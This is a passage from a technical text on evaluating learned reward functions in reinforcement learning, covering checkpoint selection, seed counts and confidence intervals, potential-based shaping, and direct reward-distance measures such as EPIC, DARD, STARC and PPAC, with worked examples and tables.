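K is the better choice for someone who plans to train for a million steps and use the resulting policy. The area under the curve matters more when the agent does useful work while it learns, or when the question is how easy a reward is to learn from. Steps to threshold measures speed but doesn't reflect what happens afterwards, such as J's fall back below 80%. One lucky checkpoint can also make an agent appear to reach the threshold too early. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* suggests requiring, for example, three consecutive scores above the threshold. Agents that never reach it need to be reported separately, because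 leaving them out would make an unreliable reward look faster to learn from than it is.

The disagreement also occurs in real experiments. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared algorithms that must earn reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. They scored each algorithm by the average height of its reward curve, divided by the best final return among the compared methods. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by final reward. On a humanoid running task, three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the safety limit during training, which the final scores did not show because all four were within it at the end.

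Dividing by the best method's return makes each score depend on which methods are in the comparison. For learned rewards, the control agent's final true return is a more stable reference, as long as returns are positive.

### Which checkpoint to score

J scores its peak of 90% only if training stops at 400,000 steps, and knowing to stop there requires the true reward, which people who need a learned reward usually don't have. Reporting the peak true score therefore uses the true reward to choose the policy, even though the agent never trains on it.

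Choosing the checkpoint with the highest learned return uses only information a deployer would have. If J's learned return rises throughout training, this rule selects the last checkpoint, which succeeds 60% of the time. The rule doesn't protect against exploitation of the learned reward, but it can help when training is unstable and both the learned and true returns are low at the end.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for systems that write rewards, switching each on in up to three existing systems across nine tasks. Scoring the checkpoint with the highest learned return was one of only four choices that clearly helped. Using the maximum benchmark score over training did not clearly help. With 30 comparisons and 95% intervals, about 0.75 apparent improvements would be expected by chance, so most of the four are probably real.

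The paper's best system for writing rewards without benchmark scores uses the same rule. The last step in that system's development raised its lead over the RDA baseline in task success from 0.01 to 0.21. That step also turned off early stopping and increased the number of training runs, so the gain can't all be attributed to the rule.

Luck also inflates peak scores, just as it inflates the score of the best of several rewards. If a policy's true success rate stays at 0.5 and the experimenter scores it on 20 new episodes at each of 20 checkpoints, the highest score will average about 0.71. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest learned return can also inflate its true score, though less, if both returns come from the same episodes, because an easy set of mazes raises both. As with choosing among rewards, rescoring the selected checkpoint on new held-out seeds removes this bias.

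*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) shows that the scoring rule can change which algorithm looks better. CURL appeared to beat DER on 26 Atari games, but CURL's published scores used a maximum, while DER's used performance at the end of training. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's rule, it did far better than CURL's published results. Every reward in a comparison therefore needs the same checkpoint rule, chosen in advance.

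### The same best policy can have different curves

Two rewards can agree completely about which policy is best and still produce very different curves. Potential shaping shows why. As before, it adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to each step's reward, where the potential $\Phi$ gives every state a number. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted extra terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

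If the potential is zero where episodes end, shaping changes the return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy and doesn't affect how the policies rank. The same holds if an episode never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

Suppose a corridor has its exit ten steps from the start, and $\gamma=0.99$. The sparse reward is 1 for reaching the exit, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. An agent that moves forwards or backwards at random, and stays put when it bumps into the wall behind the start, needs 110 steps on average to receive its first reward. Until then, every reward is 0, so the agent can't learn which direction is better.

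Now let $\Phi(s)=-d/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the exit. Each step forwards adds about 0.1 to the reward and each step backwards subtracts a little under 0.1, so the agent gets useful information from its first move. Walking straight to the exit has a discounted return of 0.914 under the sparse reward and 1.914 under the shaped one. Standing still forever has returns of 0 and 1 respectively, so the difference is 0.914 under both rewards.

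Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't have this form. Suppose the agent in the corridor receives 0.1 for each step forwards but loses nothing for stepping back. Going back and forth forever then gives a discounted return of about 5, while walking to the exit gives about 1.9. Ng and colleagues proved that an added term must have the potential form to be safe in every environment, though other terms may be harmless in a particular one.

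Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the change in speed. Many algorithms learn Q-values, which estimate the future return from taking an action in a state. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that has the potential added to its initial Q-values. Shaping by distance therefore acts as an initial guess that states near the exit are valuable. A potential that increased with distance from the exit would be a bad guess and could slow learning, though it wouldn't change the best policy.

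With a short training budget, the shaped reward can therefore pass the downstream test while the sparse one fails. With a longer budget, both agents may reach the same true return at different times, which suggests that the rewards differ mainly in how quickly agents learn from them. If both learned returns have levelled off and the true returns still differ, the rewards may favour different policies, or one agent may be stuck on a suboptimal policy. The learned returns aren't comparable between rewards. In the corridor, for example, standing still earns more under the shaped reward than walking to the exit does under the sparse one.

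### Agents trained on the same reward are not independent

If an experimenter learns ten rewards and trains five agents on each, as McKinney and colleagues did in HalfCheetah, the result is 50 curves but only ten learned rewards. A flaw in one reward can affect all five of its agents. Let $s_R$ be the standard deviation between rewards and $s_A$ the standard deviation between agents trained on the same reward. With $m$ rewards and $n$ agents on each, the variance of the overall mean is

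$$\frac{s_R^2}{m}+\frac{s_A^2}{mn}.$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.2 on a success rate between 0 and 1. With $m=10$ and $n=5$, the variance is $0.004+0.0008=0.0048$, so the standard error is 0.069. Treating all 50 runs as independent gives $\sqrt{(0.2^2+0.2^2)/50}=0.040$, which wrongly narrows the 95% interval from about ±0.16 to ±0.08.

A simple way to get this right is to average the scores of the five agents trained on each reward and treat the ten averages as the data. The formula also helps in deciding whether to add agents or rewards. Training ten agents per reward instead of five lowers the standard error only from 0.069 to 0.066, while learning 20 rewards with five agents each lowers it to 0.049. But learning more rewards may require more human comparisons.

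All this applies to judging a method that produces rewards. Someone who wants to use one particular reward doesn't need to know how much other rewards vary. If they train five agents on that reward, the standard error of the agents' mean score is $0.2/\sqrt5\approx0.089$.

### Intervals and averages across tasks

A bootstrap interval estimates the uncertainty in an average score. To compute it, the experimenter draws a new set of the same size from the observed scores, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these averages form the interval. When several agents are trained on each learned reward, each draw should take a learned reward together with the scores of all its agents. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* similarly resamples its human ratings by whole task, because clips from the same task are related.

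For comparisons across several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs within each task separately. In their Atari study, the confidence intervals pooled results from 26 games. They worked well with as few as ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. A bootstrap of ten rewards from a single task is less reliable.

The shaded band around an average curve is often a confidence interval, which shows uncertainty about the mean and narrows as runs are added. It doesn't show how much individual agents differ. For that, *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends a tolerance interval, which estimates the range containing a chosen share of agents, such as 90%. This range is more relevant to someone who will train only one agent, and it doesn't shrink to zero with more runs.

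Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This keeps a few games with extreme scores from dominating an average over many games, and detecting improvements took far fewer runs with it than with the median. But it can hide the failures that a downstream test is meant to find. If eight of ten agents trained on a reward succeed 90% of the time and two never succeed, the mean is 72% and the interquartile mean is 90%. Using the interquartile mean across tasks and reporting failed agents separately is safer.

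Performance profiles keep those failures visible. Agarwal and colleagues pool the normalised scores from all tasks into one profile and add a bootstrap confidence band around the curve.

Agarwal and colleagues also measure the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another. With the invented rewards P and Q from the discussion of thresholds, an agent trained on Q beats one trained on P in 15 of the 25 pairs, or 60%, even though P has the higher mean. The measure ignores the size of each win, so Q's two disastrous agents count the same as narrow losses. On the Procgen games, they found that several published improvements had only a 50 to 70% probability of improvement.

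### How many runs are enough

Many experiments still don't report repeated runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple training runs in 38 of them. It recommends at least five runs, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. According to *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and even 30 can be too few when a small share of agents fail badly. In one of its examples, about 5% of agents failed, so a set of ten runs would include no failures about 60% of the time.

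Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds to measure how quickly the 95% interval narrows as seeds are added. On average, it extended 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it extended about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

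A fixed number of runs therefore can't suit every experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of around ten seeds to estimate the variation, followed by a calculation based on the smallest difference that would matter. For two independent groups with standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual approximation for detecting a difference $\Delta$ is

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

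runs per group. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in post-training, reports that at its measured variation, a 5-point gain requires 16 seeds per group and a 2-point gain about 100. These numbers imply a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds.

To compare two methods of learning rewards, $n$ should be the number of learned rewards per method, and $\sigma^2$ should be the variance of the rewards' average scores, $s_R^2+s_A^2/n_A$, where $n_A$ is the number of agents trained on each reward. If $s_R$ and $s_A$ are both 0.2 and each reward has five agents, the variance is 0.048. Detecting a difference of 0.1 in success rate then takes about 75 learned rewards per method, or 375 training runs. With ten rewards and 50 runs per method, the difference must be about 0.27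 to have an 80% chance of being detected.

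## Measuring a reward without training an agent

A direct measure compares the learned reward with the true reward, or with a ranking of behaviour, and produces a single number. It doesn't require training an agent on the learned reward, whereas a downstream test can take hundreds of training runs. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) remark in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the literature doesn't define reward evaluation well, and the measures below use different criteria for when two rewards count as the same.

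### What to ignore and what to detect

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding up the squared differences between two rewards on every transition fails to show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 creates a huge difference, although every policy keeps its rank. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders.

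A direct measure should therefore ignore positive scaling, constant offsets and potential shaping. In a task that never ends, an offset of $c$ per step is a form of shaping, with $\Phi=c/(\gamma-1)$ in every state. But when episodes can end early, an offset can change the best policy, as it did in the maze that ended at the exit. A measure that ignores offsets and covers only the steps before the exit would not distinguish the maze's two rewards.

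The measure should detect any difference in how the two rewards rank policies, including policies below the best one. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, so the reward passes the downstream test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state. Comparing the two rewards directly can reveal this mistake while A is still reachable.

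Direct measures are also quick to compute. For a set of hand-written rewards in a simple task with one moving point, Gleave and colleagues computed a rough version of their measure in 17 seconds and a more precise one in under two hours.

### EPIC

Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), has two steps. The first converts each reward into a canonical form without shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

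The states $S$ and $S'$ come independently from a chosen distribution of states, and $A$ comes from a distribution of actions. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from every reward for leaving $s$ and therefore from their average, so subtracting that average cancels $\Phi(s)$. The term that starts from $s'$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the same way, and the last term removes what remains, including any constant offset.

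The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so doubling a reward leaves the distance unchanged.

A small example has two rooms, left and right, and an agent that chooses on each step which room to be in next. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in the right-hand room. A second reward adds shaping to the true reward, with $\Phi=0$ on the left, $\Phi=10$ on the right and $\gamma=0.9$. A third reward is 1 for every step on which the agent changes rooms.

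| Move | True reward | Canonical | Shaped reward | Canonical | Reward for changing rooms | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −0.5 | −10 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

All averages weight the rooms equally. Under the shaped reward, transitions from the left-hand room average 5, transitions from the right-hand room average −5, and the overall average is 0. The canonical value of moving from left to right is therefore $10+0.9\times(-5)-5-0=0.5$, the same as for the true reward. The canonical values of all four transitions match, so $\rho=1$ and the distance is 0. Without canonicalization, the correlation would be 0.71 and the distance 0.38, although the two rewards are equivalent.

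The canonical reward for changing rooms has a correlation of exactly 0 with the true one, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$. Unrelated rewards therefore score about 0.7, and only a reward that reverses the true one scores 1. The scale is also uneven near zero, where a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of 0.3 to 0.82.

### What EPIC guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. If $\pi^*_R$ and $\pi^*_{\hat r}$ are optimal for the true and the learned reward,

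$$G_R(\pi^*_R)-G_R(\pi^*_{\hat r})\le\frac{16K\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat r).$$

Here $\lVert R\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward. The number $K$ reflects how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. At any time, no transition may be more than $K$ times as likely under either policy as it is in the coverage distribution. The bound holds for any dynamics that satisfy this condition, whereas a downstream test measures regret only in the environment where it runs.

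The bound can be very loose. In the two rooms, an agent that starts on the left and maximises the true reward has a discounted return of 10. An agent rewarded for changing rooms alternates between them and gets a true return of 5.26, so its regret is 4.74. With equal weight on all four moves, $K$ is 4 and the bound is in the hundreds, although no policy can have a regret above 10. The distance would have to be about 0.02 or lower for the bound to fall below 10. The theorem shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but a distance of 0.2 in a realistic task guarantees very little.

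EPIC provides no lower bound on regret, so a large distance doesn't prove that regret is high. For example, if the environment moves the agent at random regardless of the agent's actions, all policies earn the same and regret is zero under any learned reward.

EPIC can also distinguish between rewards that share a best policy. On a 3-by-3 grid, Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards called Path and Cliff, which lead to the same route as long as every move works. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay further from a drop with a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, but training an agent on each reward and testing it where every move works could show no difference.

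These results depend on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward in the PointMaze task except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, because both policies rarely reach that spot. On transitions from a mixture of the two policies, where the agent gets around the wall and then wanders, the distance was 0.397. They recommend covering all plausible transitions and note that every black-box method, including the downstream test, gives information only about the transitions it covers.

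EPIC distances satisfy the triangle inequality, which helps when the true reward takes a lot of computation. A benchmark's creator can build a substitute that takes less computation and is within, say, 0.05 of the true reward. Any learned reward within 0.1 of the substitute is then within 0.15 of the true reward.

### DARD

EPIC's first step pairs states independently, so it needs rewards for moves that can't happen, such as a jump from one end of the maze to the other. A hand-written formula may give sensible values for such jumps, but a neural network trained only on real moves may give arbitrary ones. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this problem. It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the first step to

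$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big],$$

where a transition model $T$ supplies $S'$ as a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ as one that can follow $s'$. The last term can still combine two states that don't follow each other, but they are at least close together.

Wulfe and colleagues showed this problem in a task where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One of their rewards equals the true reward plus shaping on possible moves and random noise on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 by EPIC, close to that of an unrelated reward, and 0 by DARD. A network trained to predict the shaped reward had a distance of 0.69 by EPIC and 0.03 by DARD. When they added impossible moves to the network's training data, its EPIC distance fell to 0.014, so most of the original distance came from impossible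 moves.

The researchers chose the network's inputs in this task to make such errors likely. The effect was smaller but still clear with ordinary inputs and a simulated robot arm. There, the EPIC distance was 0.18 for the network trained on real moves and 0.03 for the other.

Whether those errors should count depends on the reward's intended use. If the dynamics might change, a move that is impossible now could become possible, so it makes sense to include it, as EPIC does. DARD assumes that the dynamics stay roughly the same. It also needs a transition model, although models learned from data gave similar distances in most of the experiments.

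DARD works poorly where neighbouring moves earn almost the same reward, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found this in PointMaze. Neighbouring moves also earn similar rewards in the invented maze, where the reward $1-d/20$ differs by at most 0.1 between the possible moves from a cell.

DARD's theory is weaker than EPIC's. The DARD paper gives no regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues show that impossible moves can still affect the DARD distance. In their example, the environment cycles through three states in a fixed order whatever the agent does. Two rewards are 0 on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones, so all policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between them is above zero.

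### STARC

Skalse and colleagues propose a family of measures called STARC, short for standardised reward comparison. It follows the same plan as EPIC and DARD but allows different choices at each step:

$$d(R,\hat r)=m\!\left(\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))},\frac{c(\hat r)}{n(c(\hat r))}\right).$$

The function $c$ removes differences that can't affect how policies rank, dividing by the size $n$ removes scale, and $m$ measures the distance between the results. If $c$ reduces a reward to zero everywhere, the division is skipped.

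STARC's $c$ must remove one difference that EPIC keeps. Suppose a step on ice leads to either of two cells with equal probability. Paying 2 for one cell and 0 for the other has the same average as paying 1 for both, so the change can't affect any policy's average return. One suitable function is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from state $s$ of some fixed policy, which can simply act at random, and $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$ and $a$. In the two rooms, a random policy's average return is 5 from either room under the true reward. Under the shaped reward it is 5 from the left and −5 from the right. The formula then gives both rewards the same four canonical values as EPIC does.

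STARC's guarantee covers all pairs of policies, not only optimal ones. Whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

$$G_R(\pi_1)-G_R(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi G_R(\pi)-\min_\pi G_R(\pi)\big)\,d(R,\hat r),$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment and the chosen version of STARC. A matching lower bound says that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

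STARC's bound compares the loss with the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound instead uses the size of the reward, which can be large even if all policies earn nearly the same. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other measure with both guarantees can differ from STARC only by bounded factors.

The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, and the constants are usually unknown, so a STARC distance can't be converted directly into a regret. In larger environments, the distance also has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues estimated distances from the true reward in a simulated task where a robot arm must reach a target. In the version of STARC they used, unrelated rewards are about 1.41 apart and opposite rewards are 2 apart.

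| Reward compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a smaller reward for a second target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is as expected, but the first distance should be 0. Skalse and colleagues think the error probably arises because the calculation adds up absolute values, so all noise counts as distance. They consider the error acceptable for ranking rewards, but an error of 0.9 could easily place an equivalent reward behind one with a small flaw.

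### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare the learned reward with a known true reward, which limits them mostly to benchmarks. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's ranking of trajectories, which are records of what an agent did in an episode. The learned reward ranks the same trajectories by return, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures the agreement:

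$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the learned reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. A safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather park. The reward agrees with people's preferences on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$. This reward still ranks the safe drive first, so a downstream test could miss the problem if safe driving is always possible.

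The maze with the moved exit, where the learned reward favours the top-right corner, shows how ties work. In this example, the reference ranking is based on the true return.

| Trajectory | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|
| To the exit, then to the corner | 1 | 79.25 |
| To the exit, then stay there | 1 | −24.5 |
| Straight to the corner | 0 | 90.5 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 |

Two of the six pairs are tied under the true reward. Only one of the other four has the same order in both rankings, with going to the exit and then the corner above staying at the start. The other three are reversed, so the coefficient is $(1-3)/\sqrt{4\times6}\approx-0.41$.

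If the exit were in the corner, the same four trajectories would give a coefficient of $4/\sqrt{24}\approx0.82$. The rankings would agree on every pair that the true reward distinguishes, but the two ties would keep the coefficient below 1. A reward that separates all trajectories can't score 1 against a yes-or-no measure of success, so the maximum possible score is worth reporting too.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes the measure as evaluating a reward function and its discount factor together, since changing the discount factor can reorder returns. Positive scaling doesn't change the ranking, and neither does potential shaping if the task never ends and the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of states. Otherwise, shaping adds a different amount to each trajectory's return. Gleave and colleagues ran into this problem when they correlated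 the returns of whole episodes that started from random positions, and two equivalent rewards came out 0.56 apart.

A person can rank only a few trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues checked how much this matters in the small world with food and water that Booth and colleagues used. They scored 54 reward functions on 1,200 trajectories and again on small subsets, using the task's own score in place of a person's rankings. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from the full set, and scores from 25 trajectories had one of 0.93. The subsets included bad, mediocre and good behaviour in equal numbers. Twelve similar trajectories would be less informative, and a larger world would probably require more trajectories.

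### Ranking everything or finding the best

Some researchers prefer this coefficient to the downstream test even when they know the true reward. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* gives two reasons. First, training any policy in its simulations of pandemics, diabetes treatment and traffic takes a lot of computation (a diabetes episode lasts 5,760 steps), and finding an optimal one is intractable. Second, the coefficient reflects how a reward ranks all trajectories, whereas a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. The paper aims to produce rewards that match what people want, whether or not those rewards train agents well.

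The argument about computation is convincing for these simulations, but the argument about the whole ranking is harder to accept because an agent in training looks for the top of the ranking. The paper computes the coefficient on 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. If the learned reward puts the worst trajectory first but orders the rest perfectly, only 499 pairs are wrong. The coefficient is then 0.992, even though an agent that maximises this reward would choose the worst trajectory if it could.

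The choice of trajectories adds to the risk. All 500 come from checkpoints of a policy as it trained on the true reward, so they vary in quality but are unlikely to include behaviour that exploits the learned reward. The paper requires a sufficiently large and diverse set, and adding trajectories from other policies would make a high coefficient stronger evidence.

### The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient

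Wang and colleagues argue that comparing pairs of trajectories is too coarse to separate good rewards from moderately good ones. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) compares a series of policies instead. It requires pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other, but not the true reward. It assumes that the better trajectories all come from an expert who is optimal for the unknown true reward, and the worse ones all come from a single weaker policy.

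1. An imitation-learning method estimates the expert's Q-values from the better trajectories.
2. A network learns to copy the worse trajectories, which gives the first policy in the series.
3. Repeated small updates shift each policy towards actions with higher expert Q-values. This produces a series that should run from worst to best.
4. Each policy plays several episodes from every starting state in the data, and the candidate reward ranks the policies by their average return.
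5. The score is the Spearman correlation between this ranking and the order of the series, averaged over starting states.

If a candidate reward ranks the best of five policies third and keeps the others in order, the correlation is 0.7. The policies never train on the candidate reward, so the same series of policies can be used to judge any number of candidates. Like the other measures, PPAC is unaffected by scaling, offsets and potential shaping.

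Wang and colleagues say that each exact update improves the policy from every state, but this seems to need a further condition. Suppose a main road earns 1, while a side road earns 2 for a good driver and −100 for a bad one. The expert's Q-values favour the side road, so an update would make a bad driver's policy take it more often. If that policy still crashed there almost every time, its average return could fall. The true reward can be used to check the series of policies, because it would score exactly 1 if they were in perfect order. It scored 0.98 and 0.99 in the experiments, so the order there was nearly right.

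### Five rewards of known design

The experiments used a MiniGrid task, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and the simulated runner HalfCheetah. For each task, Wang and colleagues built five rewards intended to range from perfect to useless. Two of the five add a bonus for a second goal, such as visiting a particular cell or keeping the runner's body at a certain height. The table shows STARC distances with a minus sign, so higher is better for all three measures.

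| Reward | Door: STARC | Door: trajectory coefficient | Door: PPAC | Runner: STARC | Runner: trajectory coefficient | Runner: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | −1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.67 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | −1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 | −0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | −1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
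| Constant (door) or random (runner) | −1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.89 | −1.00 | −0.93 |

The shaped reward scored well below the original under STARC in both tasks, and in HalfCheetah it also scored below the reward with a small bonus. An exact calculation would give the shaped reward a distance of 0, so the low scores come from poor estimates, like those Skalse and colleagues had found with the robot arm, rather than from a flaw in STARC's definition.

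The trajectory coefficient was 1.0 even for the reward with a large bonus for a second goal, largely because all the better trajectories came from a fully trained agent and all the worse ones from a half-trained agent. A reward only had to score the first agent's trajectories higher than the second's. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a more varied set, which might have revealed the bonus. The constant reward probably scored −1 in the door task because slower episodes accumulate more of it.

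PPAC gave the shaped and original rewards equal scores and put the others in the intended order. Its success depends on the series of policies used. When checkpoints from another imitation method replaced the series, the first four HalfCheetah rewards all scored between 0.95 and 0.98.

The study trained no agents on the candidate rewards, so it tested PPAC by checking whether the scores ranked the rewards in the order the researchers expected. A small bonus might not change the best policy, in which case the score of 0.64 would be too low. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score is evidence for a reward only on behaviour that the trajectories cover, and that too little data can make the expert's Q-values unreliable.

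### The five measures compared

| Measure | What it needs | What it ignores | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | True reward, transitions with broad coverage | Scale, offsets, shaping | Misses errors on rare transitions; arbitrary network outputs on impossible moves can inflate the distance |
| DARD | True reward, transitions, a transition model | Scale, offsets, shaping | Misses errors that matter only if the dynamics change; unreliable where neighbouring moves earn similar rewards |
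| STARC | True reward, access to the environment or its dynamics | Scale, offsets, shaping, how a reward is split between chance outcomes | Misses errors that matter only under other dynamics; sampled estimates can separate equivalent rewards |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A ranking of trajectories, from a person or the true reward | Scale; shaping if starting states match and the task never ends; the size of gaps between returns | Misses loopholes absent from the trajectories; one bad trajectory at the top barely lowers the score |
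| PPAC | Pairs of near-optimal and worse trajectories, access to the environment | Scale, offsets, shaping, the size of gaps between returns | Misses errors outside the behaviour of its policies; a badly ordered series distorts the score |

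## Where the downstream test and the direct measures disagree

A direct measure can replace training only if the rewards it scores well also produce good agents. The papers that introduced EPIC and DARD tested this by training agents on the measured rewards. In both, rewards that measured closer to the true reward mostly produced better agents, but later experiments found a much weaker connection.

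### Where closer rewards trained better agents

Gleave and colleagues compared four learned rewards in PointMaze. They fitted one network to the true reward's values and another to preferences, and they learned the other two rewards from demonstrations with AIRL. They also included Mirage, a reward they designed by hand that is higher near one distant spot than at the goal. They computed each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward in the original maze, using transitions from a mixture of a random and an expert policy. They then trained nine agents on each reward in that maze and nine more in the version with the wall moved.

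| Reward | EPIC distance | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to the true reward's values | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The distances split the rewards into two groups. Agents trained on the two closest learned rewards stayed within 0.4 of the control agents' return or beat it, while agents trained on the other three rewards earned at least 16 points less in either maze. The distances also indicated a problem with the two AIRL rewards that was not visible in the returns of the agents trained alongside them. Those agents earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as the control agents.

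Within each group, a reward's distance from the true reward predicts little about how well its agents do. The second AIRL reward is more than twice as far from the true reward as Mirage, but agents trained on the two did equally badly. With the wall moved, agents trained on the preference reward did better than agents trained on the true reward, and their 95% intervals (−5.22 to −4.88 and −7.14 to −5.82) don't overlap. Over the six rows, the rank correlation between closeness and return is 0.94 in the original maze and 0.60 in the maze with the moved wall.

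The two good rewards also had an advantage because Gleave and colleagues trained both on samples from the coverage distribution, labelled with the true reward. A network that fits such data well will almost certainly have a small distance from the true reward, and agents trained on it will probably do well too.

Whether the direct measures agree with the downstream test can depend on the transitions used to compute them. On transitions from a random policy, Mirage looked like the best of the five imperfect rewards. On transitions from a small square that excluded the goal, the reward fitted to the true values had a distance of 0.71, no better than an unrelated reward, even though agents trained on the fitted reward were near-expert.

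Wulfe and colleagues ran the same kind of check for DARD in their bouncing-balls task and in Reacher, where a robot arm must touch a target. They repeated every step, from collecting data to training agents, five times. The distances below use transitions from a random policy.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
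| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
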